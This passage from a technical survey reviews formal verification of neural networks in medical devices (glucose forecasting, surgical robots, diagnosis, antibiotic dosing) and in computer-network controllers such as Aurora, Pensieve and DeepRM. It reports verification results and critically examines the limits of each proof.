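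They then narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the limits by trial and error until some properties held. The table shows some results for this network and for a larger one with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Doses and meals are in the units of the simulated data.

| Inputs | Required glucose after 30 minutes | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose of 5 at the start of the hour, glucose 212–230 | At most 230 | Violated | Proved |
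| Insulin dose of 5 at the end of the hour, glucose 211–220 | At most 230 | Proved | Proved |
| Insulin dose of 5 at the end of the hour, glucose 212–222 | Below 220 | Proved | Violated |
| Meal of 20 at the end of the hour, glucose 180 | Above 200 | Proved | Proved |
| Meal of 20 at the end of the hour, glucose 180–183 | Above 200 | Violated | Proved |

These proofs are weak evidence of safety. When researchers adjust the limits until a network passes, the limits describe the network's behavior rather than a patient's needs. Bagheri and colleagues say choosing the limits requires physicians. The first two properties also don't test whether insulin lowers glucose, since a network that repeated the last reading would satisfy both. The paired check by Kushner and colleagues is better here because it compares two doses directly and needs no glucose limit.

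The small network satisfied the meal property when glucose was exactly 180, but violated it when glucose could vary between 180 and 183. The training data may partly explain such failures, because 99.75% of the samples were in the normal range.

Most checks were fast, except for a proof that if consecutive glucose readings differ by at most 20 mg/dL, so do consecutive forecasts. For the larger network, nnenum stopped with an error, so the researchers used Marabou, which took 16 days to prove this for glucose between 109 and 180 mg/dL.

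Bagheri and colleagues did not retrain the network in response to the results. They list as open problems how to trace a violation to its cause and how to train a network to satisfy such properties.

### Later forecasters and marketed devices

Newer forecasters still get the effect of insulin wrong. Namazi and Shakeri tested seven, including transformers, by changing the insulin plan of simulated patients and comparing the forecasts with the simulator's results four hours later. For changes in background insulin, six of the seven predicted the wrong direction in more than 90% of cases. They did better with boluses, predicting the right direction in 48% to 86% of cases. The seventh, DLinear, ignores insulin, so it would pass the monotonicity check for every possible input but is useless for choosing a dose.

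These tests only sample cases and don't prove anything about the rest, but they are enough to show that the problem remains. They also work on any kind of forecaster, including recurrent networks, which are commonly used for data over time. Bagheri and colleagues knew of no verifier that could check a broad range of properties on recurrent networks.

Several later studies build the physiology into the model instead of checking for it afterwards. *PMB-NN* (2026) penalises predictions that deviate from a physiological model during training, which makes correct behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* provides a guarantee by dividing the possible states into regions and forcing the network's output to stay within set bounds in each. An artificial pancreas is one of its test cases. *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural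 Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025) cites Kushner and colleagues on the danger of mistaking patterns in data for causes.

Other papers verify or design the controller. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) derives a dosing rule that provably keeps glucose within limits for every patient in a specified range, if its model of the body is right. The rule has been tested only in simulation. *Vancomycert* (2026) verifies a neural network that doses an antibiotic.

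None of these studies reports a verified network in a marketed device. Kushner and colleagues used real patients' data, but their networks never controlled a pump, so they are at the first stage of use. The network in the assurance case is at the same stage. The commercial systems that Bagheri and colleagues reviewed used simpler methods. Control-IQ, for example, predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead with linear regression, and the MiniMed pumps used a standard feedback rule. In 2026, Namazi and Shakeri still described dosing support as a promising use of glucose forecasters, and they recommended testing how a model responds to changes in insulin before trying it in a closed loop.

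## Surgical robots and clinical decision systems

A surgical robot's network moves an instrument inside the body, whereas a glucose forecaster affects a patient only through the algorithm that sets the dose. Researchers at the University of Verona and their colleagues checked two surgical networks, one that lifts tissue away from a tumour and one that steers a camera through the colon. Both studies used only simulation.

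### Lifting tissue away from a tumour

Before surgeons can remove a kidney tumour, they often have to pull aside the fat that covers it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to do this with one arm of a simulated da Vinci surgical robot. The network receives eight numbers: whether the gripper is open, the position of the instrument's tip, the position of its current target and the distance between the two. At each step, it can move the tip by 0.5 mm in either direction along each axis.

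The safety properties describe 11 limits of a safe workspace, five for approaching the tumour and six for lifting the fat. Each property requires that a movement past the limit never gets the highest score over a range of inputs. The limits keep the arm away from hard structures such as the ribs and spine, but the researchers ignored contact with soft tissue near the kidney.

The researchers calculated the violation rate as ProVe does, by repeatedly splitting the input ranges and applying interval arithmetic to each piece. A policy trained with a penalty for leaving the workspace or touching an organ had an average violation rate of 3.07%, compared with 27.02% for a policy trained without one. The two policies exposed the tumour about equally well.

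The average violation rate does not show which limits a policy breaks. The penalised policy had no violations at nine of the 11 limits, but a rate of 24.4% at the limit facing the spinal column. Another policy, penalised for violations at only three of the limits, had a rate of zero at the spine but 100% at a different limit. Which policy is safer depends on how much harm each violation would do, and Pore and colleagues suggest weighting the properties by that harm.

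In 1,000 simulated runs, the penalised policy rarely reached a state where it would make an unsafe move. However, no policy satisfied all 11 properties, so the check ranked the policies but certified none. The researchers report no verification times. They planned to test the method next on a phantom, an artificial model of the anatomy.

### Steering a camera through the colon

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) used verification to reject policies. The simulated endoscope tip is a capsule 36 mm long with a camera and a light. It moves forward at a constant 3 mm per second, and the network steers it up, down, left or right, or keeps it straight.

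To make the network easy to verify, the researchers divided each camera image into a four-by-four grid and gave the network only the average brightness of each square. A nearby wall reflects a lot of light, so a bright area means the capsule is close to the wall. They could therefore state a safety property about an image as inequalities on just 16 inputs.

There are four properties, one for each edge of the image. For example, if the squares along the top edge have a brightness between 0.8 and 1 and all the others have a brightness between 0 and 0.6, the network must not steer up.

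The researchers compared PPO, the training method they also used for tissue retraction, with L-PPO, a version that keeps total wall contact below a limit. They used VeriNet, a branch-and-bound verifier, to check the best 300 policies from each method. The table shows how many policies violated each property.

| Wall close to | PPO | L-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Top edge | 300 | 221 |
| Bottom edge | 246 | 198 |
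| Left edge | 80 | 53 |
| Right edge | 167 | 161 |
| Policies with no violation | 0 | 3 |

Both methods reached the end of the colon in every simulated test run, so these failures did not show up in the success rate. As with the Turtlebot, exact verification ruled out all but a few of a large group of policies that had seemed good. One of the three safe policies also took a shorter route than the PPO policy on three of the four colon models, so choosing it did not make navigation worse.

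In one counterexample, changing the brightness of a single square by 0.18 switched a PPO policy from a safe action to steering towards the wall. Many of the places where one PPO policy broke the properties in a simulated colon were at sharp bends. The capsule has to pass through every bend, so these violations matter more than the rare ones in the tissue study.

The four properties still leave large gaps. Each property requires the squares away from its own edge to be dark, so none of them covers a wall in the upper left corner that brightens both the top and left edges. They also don't cover any image with a square between 0.6 and 0.8. And because the capsule never stops moving forward, it can satisfy all four properties by going straight and still hit the wall.

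Corsi and colleagues built the colon models from CT scans and simulated how the tissue deforms. They left tests on a real robot to future work and did not report verification times. Both surgical networks are at the first stage of use.

### Medical images, heart signals and gene measurements

Diagnostic networks usually have many more inputs than these robots, and exact verification has made less progress with them. According to Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, networks that label every pixel of a medical image are out of reach for exact methods. Their tool offers a probabilistic check instead, which they have applied to networks that outline the lungs in chest X-rays:

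1. It trains a simpler model to imitate the network on inputs drawn at random from the region of interest.
2. It measures the simpler model's errors on a fresh sample.
3. It widens the simpler model's set of outputs by enough to cover almost all of those errors.
4. It checks whether the widened set satisfies the property.

With the settings that Tumlin and colleagues report, the method gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of inputs drawn in the same way as the samples produce an output inside the widened set. It needs 9,230 samples per property, whatever the size of the network. Each check took about two minutes on an object detector, but they report no times for the X-ray networks. The guarantee doesn't cover disturbances that the sampling leaves out.

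*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) also takes a probabilistic approach, checking policies that choose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The method, probabilistic model checking, calculates how likely an outcome is when a policy acts in a mathematical model of patients. The result can be exact for that model, but the model may be wrong about how patients respond to treatment.

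The evidence on heart and brain signals comes from approximate tools. In *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023) trained separate networks for 14 patients to detect abnormal heartbeats and for 23 patients to detect epileptic seizures. Each heartbeat network takes 320 signal values and has one convolutional layer, which slides small filters along the signal, followed by a layer of 40 neurons. The seizure networks take 2,048 values and have a second convolutional layer.

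To make local robustness easier to prove, the researchers set as many weights as possible to zero while keeping the networks' answers the same on a validation set, much as the power-grid researchers had pruned their classifiers. Sound but incomplete tools could then prove robustness for up to 34 times as many heartbeat samples and up to 24 times as many seizure samples. These are the largest ratios over a range of noise levels, so they may come from levels at which the tools had proved robustness for very few samples on the original network.

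Baninajjar and colleagues used an exact tool, Marabou, only on handwritten digits. For each of 200 images and each of the nine wrong digits, they tried to check whether a small change to the image could make a network with two layers of 50 neurons output that digit. Each of the 1,800 queries had a ten-minute limit.

| Result | Original network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 41 | 1,237 |
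| Counterexample found | 805 | 275 |
| Timeout | 954 | 288 |

For larger digit networks, more than 75% of the queries timed out. Pruning helps, but the result doesn't show that Marabou could handle the heartbeat or seizure networks.

An older study comes closer to an exact result for a diagnosis. In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) trained a network with 20 hidden neurons to distinguish two types of leukaemia by the activity of five genes. They used a model checker, a program that searches all the states a system can reach, to look for noise that would change a correct diagnosis. The model checker found no such noise for the correctly classified test samples when each input could change by up to 11% in either direction.

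However, the search covered only whole percentages, so it doesn't prove anything about the values in between. Each of the five genes has 23 possible changes, which makes about 6.4 million combinations per sample (23⁵). An ordinary computer could run all of them through such a small network. Naseer and colleagues don't report how long their own search took.

About 70% of the training samples had one type of leukaemia, and the counterexamples at higher noise levels showed that noise was more likely to make the network misclassify patients with the other type. That is a reason to collect more balanced data, but the researchers don't report retraining the network.

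### Why a robust diagnosis can be wrong

A network that labels every heartbeat normal would pass every robustness check, because no amount of noise changes its answer, but it would miss every arrhythmia. The leukaemia network misclassified two of its 34 test samples without any noise, and a robustness proof around either of them would not reveal the mistake.

Verified robustness can also improve while accuracy falls. Pruning made the seizure networks much easier to prove robust but lowered their average accuracy from 85.7% to 82.5%. A hospital that chose between the two versions by verified robustness alone would pick the less accurate one.

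A small change in input can correctly change a network's answer, as it can at the security boundary of a power grid. A fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL meets the usual threshold for diabetes and 125 does not, so a classifier that applies the threshold correctly can't be robust around it.

Small, independent changes are a poor model of faults in a heart signal, just as they are of fog on a road. A loose electrode, for example, might shift a long stretch of the signal by a large amount.

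### Properties a clinician could state

Clinicians can often say that a dose must not exceed a limit or that a higher measurement must not lower a patient's risk score. An exact verifier can check whether a neural network meets these requirements.

*Vancomycert* checks a dose limit for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. The network sets the dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood, the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. In the model of the body, a dose D raises the concentration after t hours by

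C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ and kₑ measure how quickly the body absorbs and removes the drug, and V is the volume it spreads through. The exponentials are too complicated for Marabou, but the peak always comes at the same time, t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). Its height is therefore a constant times the dose, and the property becomes linear:

current concentration + constant × dose ≤ safe limit.

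Suppose every 100 mg raises the peak by 2 mg/L, the limit is 30 mg/L and the current concentration is 20 mg/L. The network may then give at most 500 mg. The researchers verified the network's property with Marabou and used the theorem prover Rocq to show that a network with this property keeps the concentration below the limit after any number of doses, the same division of work as in the cruise-control proof.

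The guarantee depends on each patient's values of kₐ, kₑ and V, which doctors can only estimate. The model also assumes an oral dose, but hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. A network that never gave the drug would satisfy the property but leave the infection untreated, so a clinician would also want a minimum dose. The network learned from synthetic data and is at the first stage of use.

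For risk scores, the natural property to check is monotonicity, as researchers did for glucose forecasters. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues tested it on a network that predicts heart disease from patient records. The predicted risk should never fall when only the patient's resting blood pressure or cholesterol rises. The network had three layers of 16 neurons each and was 85% accurate.

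An SMT solver searched for violations around each patient in the test set. For about 75% of the patients, it found a different blood pressure at which the predicted risk moved in the wrong direction. For cholesterol the share was 88%, and when both could change it was 99%. The count included any movement in the wrong direction, however small, so these figures don't show how many violations would affect a patient's treatment.

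They then added the counterexamples to the training data, which cut the average number of test patients with a blood-pressure violation from 49 to 7 with no loss of accuracy. To remove the remaining violations, they also used counterexamples to correct predictions while the network was in use. For each patient, the solver finds the highest risk that the network gives to an otherwise identical patient with the same or lower blood pressure, and reports that risk instead.

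For example, if the network predicts a risk of 30% at a blood pressure of 120, 45% at 130 and 40% at 140, the corrected prediction at 140 is 45%. The corrected risk cannot fall as blood pressure rises, because a higher reading only adds values to the search. Accuracy stayed at 85%.

Sivaraman and colleagues report running times only for a network that predicts cars' fuel consumption. Correcting one prediction added a few seconds, while finding the worst violation anywhere in the input range took 48 minutes. A few seconds would be acceptable for most risk scores, but the time grew with the size of the network.

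Clinicians would still have to choose the range carefully. Very low blood pressure can be a sign of serious illness, so a rule that risk always rises with blood pressure may be wrong at the bottom of the range.

According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation already requires monotonic scores in parts of clinical decision support. However, exact checks may not scale to large networks. Liu and colleagues warn that solving an MILP exactly becomes impractical at around 1,000 binary variables, although a solver that stops early may already have a bound good enough to prove the property.

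### Authorised medical devices

None of these studies involves a device on the market. A web search for US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) documents on formal verification of neural networks in device submissions found no authorised device with such verification. It returned general guidance, including FDA's draft on what makers should submit, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The search did not cover FDA's device databases or the summaries of individual devices, so it doesn't rule out that a maker has used an exact verifier.

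The approval route may give makers little reason to verify their neural networks exactly. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that most AI devices so far count as moderate risk and generally go through 510(k) review, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the earlier device had no such proof, the new one probably doesn't need one either.

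Exact checks might be more useful when a device changes after approval. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers plans in which makers describe future changes to an AI device and how they will test them. A maker could include a dose limit or a monotonicity rule in such a plan and verify that each retrained network satisfies it.

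## Controllers in computer networks: congestion, video and scheduling

Software in computer networks constantly makes small decisions, such as how fast to send data, based on a few recent measurements. Engineers usually write the rules for these decisions by hand, but researchers have used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to make them. From 2019 to 2021, a group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem used Marabou to check three of these neural networks and found basic faults in each.

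### Three learned controllers

Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet. If senders exceed a link's capacity, packets of data wait in queues or get lost, and if they send too slowly, capacity goes to waste. Aurora receives three numbers for each of its last ten decisions:

- the latency gradient, which shows whether delays are growing or shrinking;
- the latency ratio, which is the current delay divided by the shortest delay so far;
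- the sending ratio, which is the rate at which packets leave divided by the rate at which they arrive, and equals 1 when none go missing.

A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero keeps it the same. *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced Aurora and reports that Aurora competes with the best existing methods even after fairly limited training.

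Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video. The video arrives in chunks of about four seconds, each available at six bit rates from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). A higher bit rate looks better but takes longer to download, and playback stops if the player runs out of video. Pensieve's inputs include the download times and speeds of the last eight chunks and the amount of video in the player's buffer.

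DeepRM assigns computing jobs to a cluster with limited processors and memory. At each step it either starts a queued job or waits.

In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues give two reasons why such controllers suit exact verification. First, the neural networks are small, with 48 neurons in Aurora, 384 in Pensieve and 20 in DeepRM. They can be small because experts have already condensed the raw data into useful measurements. Second, the inputs have plain meanings, so an engineer can describe "excellent network conditions" with a few inequalities. DeepRM is a partial exception because it receives a grid of more than 2,400 values, but the checks hold most of them constant. The yearly verification competition also includes NN4Sys, a benchmark of neural networks for computer systems.

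### First checks with Verily

Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) presented Verily in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*. To their knowledge, it was the first tool for verifying networks trained by deep reinforcement learning. Verily turns questions about a controller into Marabou queries.

Each query for DeepRM took a few seconds. Verily proved that the network starts a large job when it is the only one waiting and the whole cluster is free. But the network could also wait when half the cluster was free and five small jobs were in the queue, and it could try to start jobs when none of the cluster was free. Some inputs that seem to matter only for displaying the cluster's state as a picture could trigger bad decisions. Removing them would be an easy improvement.

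Pensieve was harder to check because some of its inputs depend on each other. Download time multiplied by speed must equal the size of the chunk, but Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so it can't represent a product of two unknowns. Fixing the download time removes this problem. For example, if an 8-megabit chunk takes 4 seconds to download, the speed must be 2 megabits per second. Kazak and colleagues therefore ran 160 queries for each property, each with different fixed download times and a realistic range of speeds. This took 100 minutes per property.

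Pensieve violated both properties. With fast downloads and a well-filled buffer, it did not always choose the highest quality, and in 55 of the counterexamples it chose the lowest. With slow downloads and an almost empty buffer, it did not always choose the lowest quality.

The third controller was Custard. This is apparently an earlier name for Aurora, since the preprint that Kazak and colleagues cite for Custard now describes Aurora. They asked whether Custard could get stuck at one sending rate on a link with spare capacity and no other senders. Verily proved in about a minute that no such steady state exists.

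### Following a controller over several decisions

A single bad decision by a network controller often does little harm, so engineers need to check sequences of decisions, in which each decision affects the controller's next inputs. For example, a sender that lowers its rate by mistake can raise it again a moment later, but one that keeps lowering its rate in good conditions ends up sending almost nothing.

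Eliyahu and colleagues built whiRL for this purpose. It uses bounded model checking, which searches for a bad sequence of at most k states, where a state is one set of inputs to the network. The user specifies which states the controller can start in, which states can follow which, and which are good or bad. whiRL then links k copies of the network, as in the Turtlebot's loop queries, and passes the problem to Marabou.

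A safety property requires that a bad state never occurs, so one reachable bad state violates it. A liveness property requires that the system eventually reaches a good state. whiRL searches for liveness violations by looking for a loop that never reaches a good state.

For example, an engineer might require Aurora to raise its rate eventually if network conditions stay excellent. Eliyahu and colleagues define "excellent" as latency gradients between −0.01 and 0.01, latency ratios between 1.00 and 1.01, and sending ratios of exactly 1. The search for a loop of two states works as follows:

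1. whiRL makes two copies of the network, with 60 inputs and 96 ReLUs in total.
2. Each decision removes the oldest measurement from the history and adds a new one, like the Turtlebot's sliding window of lidar readings. If two states alternate forever, the measurements must alternate too. The history is a, b, a, b, … in one state and b, a, b, a, … in the other.
3. All the sending ratios are 1, so only four numbers can vary: two latency gradients and two latency ratios.
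4. Marabou searches for values of these four numbers that make both copies output zero or less.

It found such values within seconds. In the counterexample, Aurora keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there. whiRL doesn't model the link, so a counterexample may contain measurements that no real link would produce. But this one is plausible, because sending less data keeps delays short and prevents losses, so conditions stay excellent while the rate falls.

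Another requirement is that Aurora slow down when it loses many packets on a link with little room for queues. Delays stay short on such a link, but sending ratios of 2 or more mean that at most half the packets arrive. whiRL found a state in which Aurora keeps its rate. It found no loop of up to eight states in which Aurora never slows down, but the search took hours for seven or eight states and timed out after 24 hours for nine. Each extra state adds 48 ReLUs to the query.

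Pensieve can't return to an earlier state because one of its inputs counts down the chunks left in the video. whiRL instead searched for short videos, 12 to 36 seconds long, in which every decision is bad. For every length it tried, it found a video that Pensieve would stream at the lowest quality after the first chunk, despite fast downloads. It found no video in which Pensieve keeps choosing a higher quality in poor conditions. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that Pensieve is cautious because its training heavily penalised interruptions in playback.

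### From short runs to unlimited ones

Bounded model checking can't rule out a violation that takes more than k states. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the tool to prove properties for runs of any length. Their version, whiRL 2.0, uses k-induction. For a liveness property, it searches for states x₁, …, xₖ such that

T(x₁, x₂), T(x₂, x₃), …, T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) all hold, and none of the k states is good,

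where T(x, x′) means that state x′ can follow state x. The sequence may start anywhere and doesn't have to form a loop. If no such sequence exists, the controller can never go k states without reaching a good one, however long it runs. This also rules out bad loops of every length, since repeating any loop long enough would give k bad states in a row. If a sequence does exist, the controller might still reach a good state later, so the tool tries a larger k.

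whiRL 2.0 settled the question about heavy losses that whiRL had left open. With k = 5, it proved in about 4.5 hours that Aurora, under heavy losses, lowers its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions. The proof covers runs of any length but needs fewer copies of the network than whiRL's search for loops of eight states.

whiRL 2.0 also reported a proof, in a few seconds and with k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. This contradicts the counterexample that whiRL had found for the same requirement, so the two results can't both be right for one network. The two studies may have checked differently trained versions of Aurora. Another possibility is that whiRL 2.0 really checked a weaker requirement, that Aurora doesn't keep exactly the same rate forever, for which whiRL had found no counterexample. An engineer would have to repeat the check before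 relying on this proof.

Another way to prove safety for unlimited time is to find an invariant. This is a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave, like the safe region in the cruise-control proof.

Useful invariants are hard to find, so whiRL 2.0 uses binary search to look for simple limits. For example, Aurora can wrongly lower its rate in excellent conditions, so the tool searches for a limit on how much it can do so. The search takes a few seconds. The result bounds a single decision, so it is not strictly an invariant, but engineers can use it to judge how serious the fault can be.

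Amir and colleagues also searched for such limits in several Aurora networks trained on the same data and earning similar rewards. Under heavy packet loss, some networks failed to slow down only if the highest recent sending ratio was at least twice the lowest. In others, failure depended on how high the ratios were. Like the Turtlebot policies, these networks behaved differently despite their similar rewards.

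For DeepRM, whiRL 2.0 let processor and memory use take any value. It proved in seconds that when the queue is full of identical jobs, the network always ranks starting the second job above waiting. With such a queue, this network therefore never waits, even if the cluster has nothing free, so the earlier counterexamples were not rare exceptions.

The table compares the two versions of the tool.

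| Controller | Requirement | whiRL | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: doesn't keep the same rate forever | No violation up to k = 10; seconds | Not listed separately |
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually raises its rate | Refuted; seconds | Reported as proved; seconds |
| Aurora | Heavy losses: lowers its rate at once | Refuted; seconds | – |
| Aurora | Heavy losses: eventually lowers its rate | No violation up to k = 8; hours. Timeout at k = 9 | Proved; about 4.5 hours |
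| Pensieve | Fast downloads: doesn't stay at the lowest quality | Refuted; seconds to about an hour | – |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads: doesn't stay above the lowest quality | No violation up to k = 8; seconds to about an hour | Narrower version proved; about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | Half the cluster free, five small jobs: starts one | Reported as proved; seconds | Proved; seconds |
| DeepRM | Nothing free, five identical jobs: waits | Refuted; seconds | Proved that it never waits; seconds |

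The 20-minute proof for Pensieve is much weaker than its description suggests. It assumes that the last eight chunks all took the same time to download, between 4 and 15 seconds, and it checks those times only in steps of 0.1 seconds. The stated aim is to show that Pensieve lowers the quality in poor conditions, but the formula only requires it not to choose the highest quality, so a network that always chose the second highest would pass.

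The first DeepRM result in the table is also less certain than it looks. Eliyahu and colleagues list this property as proved, but the sentence explaining the result describes one large job and an empty cluster. whiRL 2.0's proof does cover the five small jobs. Verily had found the opposite for those jobs, but it checked the network DeepRM's developers had released, while whiRL used a newly trained variant.

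### Properties without the mathematics

Users of whiRL have to define states, transitions and good or bad outcomes, which takes some knowledge of formal verification. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021), wanted network operators to state properties without this knowledge. Their tool offers four building blocks:

- an input has a fixed value;
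- an input lies in a range;
- an input takes one of a list of values;
- one output is, or isn't, the largest.

An operator might fix the download speed at 1,200 kbps, let the buffer vary over its full range, and ask whether the output for 1,200 kbps can be the largest. The tool translates the question into a MILP. To express that output i is the largest, for example, it adds a binary variable for every output j. Each variable equals 1 exactly when output i is at least as large as output j, and the tool requires all of them to be 1. It can also read the possible range of each input from a dataset. Operators still have to decide which questions to ask, and Dethise and colleagues don't report a trial with operators.

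They applied the tool to a Pensieve network with about 110,000 trained parameters. They searched for the smallest input change, as a percentage of each input's range, that would alter the network's decision. In an invented situation with a steady download speed, changing all the inputs by 8.1% was enough. In a recorded situation where Pensieve was nearly undecided, 4.2% was enough. If only the buffer level could change, the figures rose to 33.5% and 14%. Each search took between 16 seconds and about nine minutes.

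They also tested completely wrong inputs. In both situations, a wrong download speed could change Pensieve's decision, but wrong sizes for the next chunk never did. Surprisingly, Pensieve would make the same choice even if the 750 kbps version looked as large as the 4,300 kbps version, which would take longer to download. Most of these checks took 7 to 13 seconds, but one timed out after an hour.

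Other researchers had noticed that Pensieve rarely selects 1,200 kbps. Dethise and colleagues proved that this bit rate is never the most likely choice when the last four measured speeds were 1,200 kbps, whatever the other inputs are. They claim in their introduction that no input makes it the most likely choice, but the proof they describe requires the condition on measured speeds. Pensieve picks its bit rate at random according to the network's probabilities, so it still selects 1,200 kbps occasionally.

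The tool can't handle every controller exactly. RL-Cache, which controls what a content delivery network keeps in its caches, uses an exponential activation function that a MILP can't represent. Dethise and colleagues replaced it with a piecewise-linear approximation, so a proof about the approximation may not hold for the original neural network.

### Comparing decisions across whole ranges

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) write in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that these earlier tools check only "point properties", which fix the state and the reference action to constants. An engineer therefore has to choose which states to check and know the right action for each. That description fits Dethise and colleagues' searches for small changes. It is less accurate for whiRL, which let Aurora's sending ratios take any value from 2 upwards, although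 whiRL's users still have to choose conditions in which the right action is obvious.

Zangooei and colleagues instead compare two decisions by the same network, as Kushner and colleagues did for glucose forecasts. Let π(x) be the action that the network chooses in state x, and let s be a small change in the inputs. Their properties have the form

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every x in the input range and every allowed s,

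where f measures how much the action changes and d is the permitted amount. For monotonicity, s changes one kind of input in one direction, and for robustness it changes every input slightly. The engineer doesn't need to know the right action in any particular state, only how actions should change from one state to another.

Pensieve is difficult to verify because it has an output for each bit rate and chooses the bit rate with the largest output, and which output is largest depends on x. The tool diffRL therefore lists every forbidden pair of actions. For example, the property might be that a faster download must not make Pensieve lower the quality by three levels or more. With six quality levels, there are six forbidden pairs: three that drop by three levels, two that drop by four and one that drops by five. For each pair, a verifier checks whether one copy of the network can choose the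 higher quality while the other, with the faster download, chooses the lower. The property holds exactly when all six pairs are impossible.

Because of this tolerance, a pass doesn't extend to larger changes, whereas the glucose proof did. The property allows each change of up to 0.01 in measured speed to lower the quality by two levels, so two such changes, totalling 0.02, could lower it by four without a violation.

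Zangooei and colleagues tested three controllers with Gurobi, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, and allowed 600 seconds per query. For Pensieve, they left out Marabou because it doesn't support the network's layout. Gurobi and α,β-CROWN settled most queries when each input could vary over the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but many more queries timed out over the full range. A version of Pensieve with about 27,000 parameters had roughly 45% fewer timeouts than one with about 103,000 and earned nearly the same reward in training, so an engineer who wants proofs would do better with a smaller network.

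Using several verifiers also helped. For the larger Pensieve network, about 60% of the settled queries were settled by only one of the two tools.

The second controller, CMARS, divides radio capacity among groups of users on a mobile network. It has 19 inputs and either two or three layers of 32 neurons. In one version, which can assign up to 30 units of capacity, changing the inputs by no more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the allocation from 3 units to 29. The network was almost idle, so the extra capacity would have gone to users who didn't need it. Gurobi settled every query for the two-layer versions. Each CMARS property needed up to 210 queries, which could take 35 hours if they ran one after another and all timed out.

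The Aurora network in this study uses only the last three decisions, so it has nine inputs. Its hidden layers have 128 neurons each. The network outputs the average of a random choice that has a standard deviation of 0.5. The researchers counted a violation if a small change in the inputs could move this average from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25 or, for robustness, the other way. Each random choice then has the same sign as its average at least 69% of the time, so the choices before and after the change have opposite signs at least 48% of the time (0.69²).

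All three verifiers proved Aurora's three properties when each input could vary over 70% of its range. Over the full range, Gurobi found violations of all three properties, and the other two tools timed out. The 70% ranges cover only about 4% of the input space (0.7⁹) and leave out the extremes, so a user who checked only those ranges would have missed every violation.

### Did a counterexample change any controller?

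Eliyahu and colleagues suggest using counterexamples to show that a network needs more training, to add to its training data, or to identify situations in which other software should override it. None of the verification studies reports that anyone retrained, overrode or withdrew one of these controllers because of a counterexample.

Eliyahu and colleagues tested whether longer training would help by repeating their checks during training, over seven episodes for Aurora and ten for Pensieve. After the first episode, Aurora already satisfied every property it would eventually pass, and it never satisfied the others. Pensieve, too, was quick to learn the one property it satisfied. More training of the same kind therefore seems unlikely to fix these faults. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest rewarding Pensieve more for using the available capacity, but don't report trying it. They leave training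 on counterexamples to future work, as do Zangooei and colleagues five years later.

Overrides would be simpler. Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, notes that DeepRM's developers had already added an override that makes the system wait if the network tries to start a job that doesn't exist. A similar rule for jobs that don't fit would stop the network from starting work on a full cluster. But Katz says only that the faults Verily found might require more rules in future. The developers based the existing rules on their observations, not on a verifier's results.

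Later work on Aurora addresses the same kinds of faults in other ways. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023) targets a fault that whiRL had found, in which Aurora lowers its sending rate in nearly perfect conditions, but it takes its examples from recorded runs rather than from a verifier. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds engineers' rules to the training reward and reports promising early results on congestion control.

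*Canopy* (2024) checks a congestion controller during training and rewards it for satisfying the desired properties. The motivation is that when a finished controller fails a check, the engineer can only train another and hope that it passes. Like the method of Giraud and colleagues for power grids, *Canopy* uses approximate bounds instead of an exact verifier.

Verification has had a clearer effect on which Aurora network researchers choose. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), researchers trained more than 100 Aurora networks and kept 16 with high rewards. In training, the starting rate was at most 1.5 times the link's capacity. The researchers wanted to find which networks would cope with starting rates of up to eight times capacity. They used a verifier to measure how strongly the networks could disagree about the same input, and repeatedly removed those that disagreed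 most with the rest.

This removed all nine networks that did badly in simulations of the harder conditions, and the network it finally selected did best. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes the same method at greater length. As with the Turtlebot, researchers used the verifier to choose among networks they had trained for the study, but did not use it to repair any.

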